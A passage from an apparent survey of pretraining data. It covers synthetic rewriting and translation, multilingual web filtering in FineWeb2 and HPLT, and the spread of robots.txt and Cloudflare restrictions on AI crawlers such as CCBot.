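A model can also translate pages into English, which may add material that English websites don't cover. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026) describes how Hugging Face did this for more than 500 languages. Hugging Face took pages from FineWeb2, up to 50 billion tokens per language, and translated them with Gemma 3 27B in chunks of at most 512 tokens, with a sliding window to preserve context. It left out languages whose available text was mostly Bible passages and Wikipedia.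 *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) reports an output of over a trillion translated tokens, about a quarter the size of DCLM-Baseline.

The dataset was built mainly to improve translation from English into other languages, and each entry pairs the original with its translation. Hugging Face also trained English-only models on the translations and found they performed about as well as models trained on FineWeb, though InfoQ gives no scores. Because FineWeb is only lightly filtered, the result suggests that the translations are as useful as ordinary English web text, but it is little evidence of how they compare with strictly selected text.

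### Variety and errors

A model that performs the same task billions of times tends to repeat itself. When Niklaus and colleagues asked Qwen 3 for 10,000 mathematical problems, 7,619 of the outputs began with "Problem:". SmolLM2's outputs had 1,897 different openings and made better training text, although many of its problems lacked a complete solution. Nguyen and colleagues counted distinct word pairs in samples of equal length and found the most in web text. Their own rewrites had the second most, followed by the three kinds of Nemotron-CC text they examined.

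Mixing generated text with web text limits the damage. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, generated text helped at every share from 10% to 90% and worked best at 60% to 80%. But the models did worse on HellaSwag and another test of common sense, which suggests that rewriting removes some of the everyday language those tests depend on. These were short runs with small models, so they can't show what happens when each generation of models trains on text generated by the previous one.

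Errors are harder to measure. Su and colleagues did not check whether their rewrites were accurate, and they suspect that invented facts caused the small drops in some test scores. The surgery article shows that a rewriter can add a claim that was not in the original. Mohri and colleagues pointed out that plausible falsehoods can mislead a model of any size.

Nguyen and colleagues found that their rewrites raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 23.4% to 26.6%. This suggests that the rewrites do not make the model less truthful on average, but a model could still learn particular errors without scoring lower on such a test. *RePro* (2025) trains a small model to rephrase faithfully and reports twice the gain of Nguyen and colleagues' method with a rewriter 70 times smaller.

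### Text in the format of the tests

Short-answer questions resemble benchmark items, so training on them may raise scores without teaching much else. At the 3B scale, Nguyen and colleagues found that a model trained on web pages with Nemotron-CC's questions attached scored 38.0 on MMLU, compared with 25.1 for one trained on DCLM's filtered web text. The two models' CORE scores were nearly the same (36.3 and 36.2). Nemotron-CC's pages differ from DCLM's, so the questions may not explain the whole MMLU gap. Su and colleagues' larger models gained only 0.2 points on MMLU from generated text that included questions, perhaps because the models had already learned the format.

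Niklaus and colleagues also found that training on pages rewritten as tables followed by questions raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag. They found fewer leaked test questions in the rewrites than in the original pages, so leaks probably didn't cause the gain. Practice at answering questions is useful for a chatbot, but a builder who compares datasets by benchmark score alone will overrate this kind of text.

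### Dependence on other companies' models

Many open corpora now contain text generated by models that are not fully open. Nemotron-CC uses Mistral NeMo, *Recycling the Web* uses Llama, and FineTranslations uses Gemma. Researchers can trace a rewrite to the original web page, but they can't trace the source of anything the model added.

Licences are another constraint. Meta's licence for Llama 3 barred people from using the model's output to improve other language models. Llama 3 had rated the training examples for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, so Su and colleagues left the classifier out of their pipeline for licensing reasons. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that some of the best mathematical datasets lacked permissive licences, so they generated new datasets modelled on them. Builders can sometimes avoid the problem by using a fully open model, such as SmolLM2, which generated FinePhrase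 and did better than the other small models that Niklaus and colleagues tried.

### Why Olmo 3 adds task-style text last

Ettinger and colleagues used data they call natural for the main pre-training stage of Olmo 3. They kept generated questions, worked solutions and instructions for midtraining, the 100-billion-token stage that follows. Text they label synthetic makes up about 58% of the midtraining mixture, but only about 1% of all the larger model's training text before it was trained to converse and follow instructions.

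Scarcity explains only part of this. Most of these datasets are too small for a run of several trillion tokens, but the pool included 487 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC's questions and answers, enough to make up 8% of the main mixture. Ettinger and colleagues used only 5 billion of them, all in midtraining.

They designed the later stages to strengthen the skills that further training builds on, such as mathematics, code and following instructions. Adding such text late also makes it much easier to test. They could continue training an already trained model on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion of web text, then compare it with a model that continued on web text alone. They tested 25 mathematical sources this way, in 80 short runs. Testing the same sources in the main stage would have required much longer runs, and higher scores would have been hard to interpret,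 because text in the format of a test can raise scores by itself.

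## Adapting the pipeline to other languages

About 40% of the documents that Hugging Face extracts from Common Crawl pass FineWeb's check for English. *FineWeb2*, by researchers at Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL, starts from the other 60%. The team processed 96 snapshots and released about 5 billion documents, or 20 terabytes of text, in 1,868 combinations of language and script (writing system).

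### Why English rules fail elsewhere

Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would count far fewer than 50 words in a Chinese translation of the invented page about mending a tyre, and would delete it. A program that split the words correctly would probably delete it too, because MassiveText's rules require an average word length of 3 to 10 characters and most Chinese words have one or two.

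Rules based on punctuation and common words also fail in other languages. Thai sentences usually end with a space, and Hindi has its own full stop, so a rule that looks for English punctuation could mistake ordinary prose for a navigation menu. A list of common English words matches almost nothing in Turkish. Translating the list is not enough, because German, for example, has "der", "die" and "das" where English has only "the".

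FineWeb2 tested the English thresholds unchanged on nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. It rejected any setting where a single rule would delete more than 75% of the text in at least one language, or where the rules deleted nothing. The English thresholds failed this check for two of the three groups of rules.

### Identifying the language

FineWeb used a fastText model that identifies 176 languages. FineWeb2 uses GlotLID, which identifies 1,880, treats each script separately and has labels for noise such as badly decoded files. Models trained on text selected with GlotLID did better in languages with plenty of text and slightly worse in those with little. The team chose GlotLID for its coverage.

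One confidence threshold doesn't suit every language, because a classifier is less sure about a language with close relatives. After training models on text selected at many thresholds, the team settled on a formula that uses the classifier's scores for all the pages it assigns to a language:

threshold = median − standard deviation, but at least 0.3 and at most 0.9

The formula gives a threshold of 0.9 for Russian and 0.3 for Swahili, where it removes 64% of the pages. The Swahili model's average score rose from 8.8 to 10.9. The formula's threshold fell within the best-scoring range for seven of the nine languages, although many of the score differences between thresholds were only a few tenths of a point.

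Small languages have a worse problem. If a language's share of the web is x and the classifier wrongly gives its label to a fraction f of all other pages, the share of labelled pages that are really in the language is:

precision = (x × recall) / (x × recall + (1 − x) × f)

Suppose that one page in 100,000 is in the target language, and that a classifier finds 95% of those pages (its recall) but also wrongly assigns one in every 1,000 other pages to the language. Its precision, the share of the pages it selects that are actually in the language, is then below 1%, even though the classifier would look excellent on a test with equal numbers of pages in each language.

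To find pages labelled with the wrong language, the FineWeb2 team listed words that occur almost only in one language, with at least 85% of their occurrences in a labelled collection being in that language. They counted a page as probably mislabelled if it contained none of the words listed for its language. In about a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of pages failed this test, and the team deleted the failing pages in those languages. They kept pages whose web addresses pointed to the language, such as those containing "naija" for Nigerian Pidgin, which shares most of its words with English. Native speakers then checked 2,000 random pages in each of three languages.

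| Language | Precision before | Precision after | Real pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki (Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

FineWeb2 lists 2.4 million documents as Moroccan Arabic. If the audit's figure holds for the released data, only about 98,000 of them are in that language.

### Setting the rules from each language's own text

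To count words, the team used existing word-splitting programs. Where a language had none, they used a related language's program, such as the Italian one for Neapolitan. They then built a list of common words for each language by taking every word above a set frequency in its Wikipedia, and kept only pages containing at least two words from the list.

Dagbani has about a million native speakers and little presence online, yet the pipeline initially labeled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani. Most of it was English and German. The common-word rule had removed very little because the Dagbani word list, which was built from Wikipedia, contained English words. Editors of small Wikipedias often copy English articles to translate them later. After the team removed such articles and rebuilt the list, the rule deleted more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani text.

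Some limits, such as the minimum of 50 words, are the same for every language. For the others, the FineWeb2 team compared several ways of converting an English threshold, training 207 models on 29 billion tokens each. A different method won for each group of rules:

- For FineWeb's own rules, such as the one on lines without final punctuation, the threshold cuts off the most extreme 10% of pages in the language's Wikipedia.
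- For rules on word length and on words without letters, the threshold removes the same share of text as the English one removes in English.
- For rules on repetition, the threshold lies as many standard deviations from the language's average as the English one does from the English average.

For example, if repeated lines make up 5% of an average English page, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a limit of 20% is three standard deviations above the average. In a language with an average of 8% and a standard deviation of 6 points, the equivalent limit is 26%.

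Filtering clearly helped, but no method won consistently across languages. The winning methods had average ranks between 2.2 and 3.2 among seven or eight options, compared with 6.2 to 7.0 for no filter.

### Restoring copies

FineWeb2 runs MinHash over all the snapshots of a language together, keeps one copy of each page and records how many there were. To judge which numbers of copies indicate a good page, it groups pages by that number and measures what share of each group the filters delete. Pages in the group with the lowest deletion rate get a weight of 10, so they appear ten times in the training data. Pages in groups with a rate above the overall average get a weight of 1, and the rest fall in between. If the average rate were 40% and the lowest 20%, pages in a group with a rate of 30% would appear five or six times.

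In French, the rules deleted an above-average share of the pages that occurred only once, and also of the most heavily copied pages. Weights that simply rise with the number of copies would therefore give high weight to some of the worst text. The method also works without a quality classifier, which many languages lack.

### How well the method works

Good tests are scarce outside English. Many of the available tests are machine translations, and others are so hard that small models only guess. FineWeb2 tried 197 tests and kept 84. The table shows average scores after each step of the pipeline, for models trained on 350 billion tokens.

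| Language | Language check only | Duplicates removed | Rules applied | Copies restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |

The rules and the restored copies helped in all six languages. There was too little text even for these tests. The paper's word counts and tokens-per-word figure imply that FineWeb2 has about 47 billion tokens of Thai, so a run of this length would go through the filtered text more than seven times.

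Models trained on FineWeb2 did better than models trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. Five of the 14 were not used to design the pipeline, so they are a fairer test of it.

| Language | FineWeb2 | CulturaX | HPLT 2.0 | Unfiltered Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 17.0 | 16.4 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Indonesian | 20.3 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| Italian | 18.6 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
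| Japanese | 21.8 | 18.0 | 13.6 | 16.1 |
| Vietnamese | 21.1 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 17.1 |

FineWeb2 came first in three of these five languages and apparently in eight of the nine used in its design. Tuning on those nine may explain some of its advantage in them. In some languages, a corpus that specialists built for that language alone did better than FineWeb2.

Such specialists can add what an automatic method leaves out. For their German model, Gold and colleagues translated the keywords in C4's rules and adjusted the limits on word length. Their pipeline reduced 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion, more than three times the 262 billion German words in FineWeb2. Much of the difference is probably repeated text, since they removed duplicates only within each snapshot.

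Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, refiltered FineWeb2's Turkish text because its rules had let through gambling pages and advertisements written in correct Turkish. No Turkish quality classifier existed, so they had a language model score about 6,000 documents. A fastText classifier trained on these matched only about 54% of the scores. A larger Turkish model matched 71%, but could process fewer than 100 documents a second. They therefore trained a second fastText classifier on the larger model's decisions for 480,000 documents. It agreed with the larger model 94% of the time and ran about 90 times faster, but presumably also learned any mistakes the larger model made.

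### Other multilingual corpora

The largest open multilingual corpus is HPLT, from the European academic project High-Performance Language Technologies. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes its third release, which combines 57 Common Crawl snapshots with 3.3 petabytes of crawls from the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. The release contains 29 billion documents in 198 combinations of language and script. All token counts below use Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer.

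| Corpus | English tokens | Tokens in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 | 16 trillion | 13 trillion |
| FineWeb with FineWeb2 | 17 trillion | 4.9 trillion |
| HPLT 2.0 | 3.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion |
| MADLAD-400 | 1.7 trillion | 2.7 trillion |

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that the second release contains 8 trillion tokens in 193 languages. The table gives 11.1 trillion, presumably because the two counts used different tokenizers. A planned fourth release would include the unfiltered documents, close to 500 terabytes compressed, but HPLT's download site lists only the first three releases.

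The biggest corpus did not produce the best models. For each of seven European languages, Oepen and colleagues trained a model with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each corpus. MADLAD-400 produced the best models, followed by HPLT 3.0, and FineWeb2 and HPLT 2.0 were about level. MADLAD-400 has only about 10 billion tokens of Catalan, so its Catalan model trained on the same text ten times. Oepen and colleagues don't explain the result and call for further study. It suggests that careful selection can matter more than quantity for small models in mid-sized languages.

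Fluent readers found documents in HPLT 3.0 that were labelled with the wrong language. Between 66% and 75% of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian. Quality was harder to judge. One reader marked 34% of the Czech texts as unnatural, while another marked only 1%.

### How fast the supply falls

The next table gives HPLT 3.0's token counts for several languages and the largest model each could train in one pass, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

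| Language | Tokens | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 16 trillion | 800 billion |
| Spanish | 658 billion | 33 billion |
| French | 584 billion | 29 billion |
| Czech | 126 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Finnish | 73 billion | 3.7 billion |
| Catalan | 22 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Basque | 3.2 billion | 160 million |

The table somewhat overstates English's lead, because HPLT removed near-copies of English pages only within each crawl. Still, English has about 5,000 times as much text as Basque, and better methods can't close a gap that large. HPLT 3.0 used almost five times as much raw Common Crawl data as HPLT 2.0, but its Catalan text grew only from 18 to 22 billion tokens and its Galician text from 2.7 to 3.1 billion. The growth was small partly because HPLT 3.0 removed duplicates more strictly.

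Languages with less data than Basque have very little. *MrBERT* (2026) reports a training mix of 6.1 trillion tokens, including 0.64 billion in Irish and 0.19 billion in Occitan. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that the Somali part of HPLT 2.0 has about 505 million tokens and that 17.3% of it consists of exact duplicates. Of the 1,868 language and script combinations in FineWeb2, only 203 have at least 10,000 documents. In 70% of the combinations, more than half the documents come from Bible sites or Wikipedia and its sister projects, so a model trained on them would learn from a narrow range of subjects and styles.

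Builders can use text from outside Common Crawl. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) applies FineWeb2's Portuguese thresholds to Portugal's national web archive and yields 41 billion tokens of European Portuguese. Machine translation can add more text. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) describe a trillion-token translated corpus in 36 languages.

### A model for 34 European languages

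The Latvian company Tilde trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, mostly from corpora such as HPLT, MADLAD-400 and FineWeb2 (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). Although these corpora had already been through general filters, the team examined the 300 most frequent web domains in each language and found unsafe sites and poor machine translations. They used these findings to write URL filters for each language, and added official lists of sites that EU countries have banned for spreading propaganda.

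Propaganda remained in the Russian text, so the team sorted the documents into 200 topics by vocabulary and deleted the topics with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The method is crude because it deletes reliable history articles along with false ones.

They then repeated text in the smaller languages up to about 2.4 times.

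| Language | Distinct tokens (billions) | Average uses | Tokens in training (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latgalian (eastern Latvia) | 0.01 | 2.34 | 0.03 |
| Maltese | 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.1 |
| Latvian | 9.8 | 2.35 | 22.9 |
| Lithuanian | 18.0 | 1.45 | 26.1 |
| Swedish | 26.1 | 1 | 26.1 |
| German | 176.6 | 1 | 176.6 |
| English | 397.4 | 1 | 397.4 |

Bergmanis and colleagues chose to use only a small fraction of the English text that exists. Repeating text added only 116 billion tokens to the total, and Latvian still had about a seventeenth as much text as English. They therefore also gave the languages more equal shares during the first 7.5% and the last 25% of training.

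Human judges found up to ten times fewer language errors in the model's writing than in Gemma 2's, with the largest gains in smaller languages. But the model scored 59.9 on translated MMLU questions, while the best of three rival models scored 69.3. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of cleaning, repetition and the order of training. The results suggest that a model can learn to write a language well from a few billion tokens if it also learns from larger languages, but that it needs more text, which can be in any language, to learn about the world.

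## How websites are closing to crawlers

Most of the text in open corpora is there because website owners let Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, copy their pages. Until 2023 few owners objected. Since then a growing number have blocked the crawlers that gather text for AI. Many of them also block CCBot, because AI companies train on Common Crawl's archive.

### Ways to refuse a crawler

The simplest way is a rule in robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. Each group of rules names a crawler and lists the paths it may or may not fetch. Two lines keep CCBot out of a whole site:

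```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash covers every page. An asterisk in place of the name applies the rule to every crawler the file doesn't name elsewhere. The convention dates from the mid-1990s, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, formalized it in 2022. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, CCBot stops when it finds these lines and rechecks the file from time to time, so a site owner can let it back in by deleting them.

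Any program can ignore robots.txt or use another crawler's name. Common Crawl knows that some crawlers pose as its own crawler, CCBot, so it runs CCBot from fixed IP addresses that website owners can check.

Site owners can also write restrictions into their terms of service. Terms can set conditions that robots.txt can't express, such as non-commercial use only, and a court might enforce them. But crawlers can't easily act on legal documents, and most ignore them. A login page or paywall does stop crawlers, but it also blocks readers who have no account.

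The last method is to block the crawler's requests. The web server, or a network company that handles the site's traffic, recognizes a crawler by its name or address and returns an error instead of the page. Cloudflare, which many websites use for speed and protection, offers this as a setting, and a site's owner may not know that it is on. *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) advises owners to look for blocks that their hosting company, network or legal department set up. *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* (Mohanadasan, 2026) gives the same warning about CCBot. Blocking works even on crawlers that ignore robots.txt, as long as the server or network can recognize them. These blocks don't appear in robots.txt, so surveys of those files miss them.

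### Why obedient crawlers lose the most

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so crawlers can ignore it. CCBot identifies itself and complies. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two 2025 studies which found that CCBot and the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta followed robots.txt. Other crawlers comply less reliably. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers put test files on their own servers and found that compliance varied by type of bot.

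Crawlers from the big AI companies request robots.txt often, even though it makes up a tiny share of their traffic. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days to just over 50 publisher properties, and that only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt. That is roughly 1,000 requests for the file per property per day, which is plenty, because a crawler needs the file only occasionally, however many pages it fetches.

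Companies that obey the rules can still buy the text from scraping firms or publishers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others, and they attribute this to licensing agreements. Common Crawl gives its archive away and has no comparable budget. A newspaper's rules can therefore leave its articles available to OpenAI but missing from open datasets.

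Sites also gain little from allowing CCBot. In a September 2026 survey by Zyte, a web scraping company, 12 sites blocked CCBot for every one that explicitly allowed it (*Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*). The ratio was 2 to 1 for OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's web search and can send visitors to them.

### *Consent in Crisis*

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of these restrictions. It covered about 14,000 web domains from three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 3,950 of them came from merging the lists of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each corpus. The other 10,000 were drawn at random from the 10.1 million domains that appear in all three.

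For each domain, they collected monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service, dated January 2016 to April 2024, from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. They sorted the rules by strictness and estimated how many of each corpus's tokens came from restricted domains. The table gives their estimates for April 2024, with 95% confidence ranges.

| Corpus | Restricted by robots.txt | Restricted by terms of service |
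|---|---|---|
| C4 | 5.0% (± 1.5) | 43.2% (± 15.2) |
| RefinedWeb | 6.6% (± 2.3) | 52.8% (± 30.3) |
| Dolma | 5.6% (± 1.9) | 52.3% (± 15.4) |

The share of tokens restricted by robots.txt had been about 1% in mid-2023. Among the largest sources it rose much faster, from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites changed most, with nearly 45% of the tokens from large news sites fully restricted by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. The steep rise began just after OpenAI and Google announced the names that sites could list in robots.txt to refuse AI training.

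The figures for terms of service are far less certain, as the ranges show, because a small random sample represents millions of minor sites. The figures also include terms that restrict crawling in general, many of which have nothing to do with AI.

The robots.txt figures overstate the loss to Common Crawl. Longpre and colleagues counted a domain as restricted if it fully barred at least one crawler from a group that included five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. A site that barred only OpenAI therefore counted, although CCBot could still copy it. Their breakdown for C4's largest sources gives a better idea:

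| Crawler's operator | Share of tokens from sites that bar it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google (AI training) | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
| Google (search) | 1.0% |

Few website owners probably had reason to trust Meta more than Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues think that owners don't know the names of all the crawlers, or can't keep their lists of blocked crawlers up to date. They also found that 4.5% of websites barred "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic did not recognize as its own, without barring its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

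"Consent in Crisis" forecast that another 2 to 4% of the tokens in each corpus it studied would be fully restricted by April 2025. The later surveys can't confirm this, because they count websites instead of tokens.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched robots.txt from the million websites that Chrome users visit most. They found that 9.5% barred CCBot completely and 10.6% barred GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. The share barring GPTBot rose to 25.2% among the thousand most visited sites.

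AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) covers the top 10,000 domains in Tranco, a public ranking. AnswerIndex is a little-known publisher, but it released its results for every site. It first reported that 26.1% of sites barred CCBot, then corrected this to 17.8%. The first figure included 715 sites that denied access to robots.txt. The IETF standard lets crawlers treat such sites as having no robots.txt, and therefore no restrictions, so AnswerIndex dropped them and kept the 6,368 sites whose files it could read. But a server that denies access to robots.txt may also deny access to its pages, so the share of sites closed in practice could be above 17.8%.

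The highest figure comes from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Its *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 41.3% of sites refuse CCBot, more than refuse ByteDance's or OpenAI's crawler. The sample is presumably mostly news publishers.

| Survey | Date | Sites | Share refusing CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top million in Chrome | 9.5% |
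| Zyte | Published September 2026 | 11,100 popular landing pages | 7.3% by name |
| AnswerIndex | November 2026 | 6,368 of the top 10,000 | 17.8% |
| IPTC | 2026 | Sites crawled by the IPTC | 41.3% |

The samples differ too much for these rows to show a trend. AnswerIndex's two counts, six days apart in November 2026, were almost identical. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* summarizes a longer study that found that AI rules in robots.txt surged at first and then grew more slowly.

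Zyte found that 39.9% of top sites were closed to at least one AI crawler, assuming crawlers obey robots.txt. The robots.txt files of 12.7% of sites barred at least one AI crawler by name, and those of another 27.2% used an asterisk to bar all crawlers. Zyte acknowledges that some of the blanket rules may be much older than the dispute over AI.

Zyte's 27.2% is hard to reconcile with the other surveys. A blanket rule also blocks Google's search crawler and OAI-SearchBot unless the robots.txt file makes an exception for them, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 4.0% of sites barred Google's search crawler, and AnswerIndex found that 6.7% barred OAI-SearchBot. Zyte may have counted rules that cover only part of a site, or refusals like those that misled AnswerIndex. It also sells tools for getting past blocks, so it has a commercial interest in making the web look closed to crawlers.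 For popular sites in general, the evidence better supports an estimate that between a tenth and a fifth block CCBot.

In all the surveys, news sites restrict crawlers far more often than other sites do. Zyte found that 64% of newspapers barred at least one AI crawler by name, while no site in market research or outsourcing did. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched 3,668 news outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for accuracy and political slant. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% barred GPTBot, compared with only 3.7% of those rated low. The outlets that stay open are therefore less reliable on average.

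### Blocking by default

When a website owner blocks crawlers by name in robots.txt, a new crawler gets whatever the file's default rule allows until the owner learns that it exists, as *aipref update*, a note on the IETF's work, explains. Some publishers therefore block AI crawlers by default. Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, reports that Reuters and Time now admit only AI bots on an approved list. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because a large AI company can negotiate a place on such a list, but a university project or a small archive has to persuade each publisher separately.

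Cloudflare has brought similar controls to ordinary websites. In July it announced that all customers could manage bots for search, AI agents and training separately, and could protect pages that carry advertising (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). In August, according to Rijo's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026), it began writing customers' choices into their robots.txt files and refusing AI training by default on domains funded by advertising.

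That default could affect a lot of text. Longpre and colleagues roughly estimate that sites with advertising supplied 23.5% of C4's tokens, 34.8% of Dolma's and 44.8% of RefinedWeb's. Only some of these sites use Cloudflare, and owners can change the setting, but many people leave defaults unchanged.

Cloudflare had planned to go further, with defaults due on 15 September that could have blocked Google's main crawler on sites that refused AI training, and so removed those sites from Google's search results (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare's AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot*). It dropped this plan and introduced a setting, agreed with Apple, Google and Microsoft, that refuses training but keeps a site in search (Cloudflare, 2026, *Have it both ways*). By then, 17% of the sites on its network blocked AI training and fewer than 1% blocked search (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot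 block for sites refusing AI training*). The older "Block" setting still exists, and Fox warns that owners who choose it for AI training instead of "Disallow AI Training" also block the search crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft.

### Signals about use, and payment

A rule in robots.txt specifies which crawlers may fetch a page, but not how the page may be used afterwards. Linguists, security researchers and AI companies all use Common Crawl's archive, so a site owner who objects only to AI training has to block its crawler, CCBot, altogether.

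Since early 2025, an IETF group called AI Preferences has been working on a standard way for websites to state their preferences about AI use of their pages. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group has adopted two drafts, one that defines the kinds of use and one that specifies how a site attaches its preferences to its pages. By November 2026, the group had nearly settled a definition of AI training and provisionally agreed on one for search, but members were still arguing over uses such as fetching a page to answer a chatbot user's question. The second draft, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), proposes a "Content-Usage" line that a site can put in robots.txt or send with each page.

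On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a simpler proposal, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed it the same day. The site writes an ordinary robots.txt rule but names a use where the crawler's name would go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
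```

This disallows training on everything except the press kit, for all participating companies at once. Existing crawlers can read the file without new parsing software because its format is unchanged.

By the end of October, no company had said it was already following the rule. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google plans to start early that year. Anthropic has begun building support. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months" and keeps the company's existing controls. Meta has made no commitment. The proposal has no official standing at the IETF, which lets anyone submit a draft and receives more than 1,000 a year. Cooper thinks it could become the standard in practice anyway, since the largest search and AI companies support it.

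Publishers' representatives are less impressed. Abu-Fadel quotes Paul Bannister of Raptive, who called the rule "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying text from scrapers or using Common Crawl. If a site adds the new rule but leaves CCBot alone, the pledges don't guarantee that a company will respect the rule when it takes the same pages from Common Crawl's archive, so the safe choice for an owner is still to refuse CCBot. Dataset builders could make this less necessary by checking the robots.txt files that Common Crawl saves with its snapshots and dropping the pages of sites that refuse training.

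Other signals are also available. Cloudflare offers a line for robots.txt, such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no". A site that leaves a use out of the line expresses no preference about it. The IPTC recommends thirteen techniques to publishers. Most earlier signals have not been widely adopted. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the "noai" tag, which a site can add to individual pages, on fewer than 0.2% of the pages they analysed.

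Two schemes also let websites ask for payment. Really Simple Licensing, which a group of publishers and web companies launched in September 2025, lets robots.txt point to machine-readable licence terms, including a fee. Cloudflare began a private test of its pay per crawl scheme in July 2025. Its servers send crawlers a "payment required" message with a price, and release the page only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. The October 2026 pledges cover permission to train but not payment.

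A free archive could not afford even a low price per page. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent each, the 2.2 billion pages in the November 2026 snapshot would cost $2.2 million.

### The arguments for and against blocking

Longpre and colleagues call academic and non-commercial users "secondary victims" of the conflict between websites and AI companies. Website owners refuse access to Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, and to the Internet Archive to stop AI companies from downloading the copies they make. Some owners refuse every crawler because listing the AI crawlers individually takes too much work. More than 10,000 research articles have cited Common Crawl, many in fields far from AI. Rules meant to enforce non-commercial terms can also shut out academic crawlers that the terms would permit.

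Blocking may also make the archive less representative. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the FineWeb text from 2020 with that from 2025 and found that the share of tokens from outlets with high factual ratings had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26%. Blocking is a likely cause, but year-to-year changes in which pages Common Crawl chooses and the growth of the web could also have contributed. Because the share was already tiny, the fall matters more for what a model learns about current affairs than for the corpus as a whole.

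Publishers argue that open publishing was an exchange in which search engines copied their pages and sent back readers, whose visits paid for the writing. The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* argues that Google's AI answers take a great deal from websites but return little traffic, because hardly anyone clicks on the sources. The Keyword cites figures from Press Gazette and Chartbeat that put the fall in Google's traffic to publishers at about a third in the year to November 2025. Publishers that lose readers this way have little reason to keep their pages free. Longpre and colleagues expect smaller publishers to move behind logins or leave the web.

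But the traffic figures are evidence about AI answers in search, not about training, so refusing CCBot won't bring those readers back. The better argument for refusing it is commercial, since a publisher can hardly sell a company text that the company can download free from an archive. Fox recommends that most sites allow training. Her history of earlier disputes includes publishers who wanted to keep their stories out of Google News because they expected readers to come to them directly, but the readers didn't.

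### What old snapshots keep

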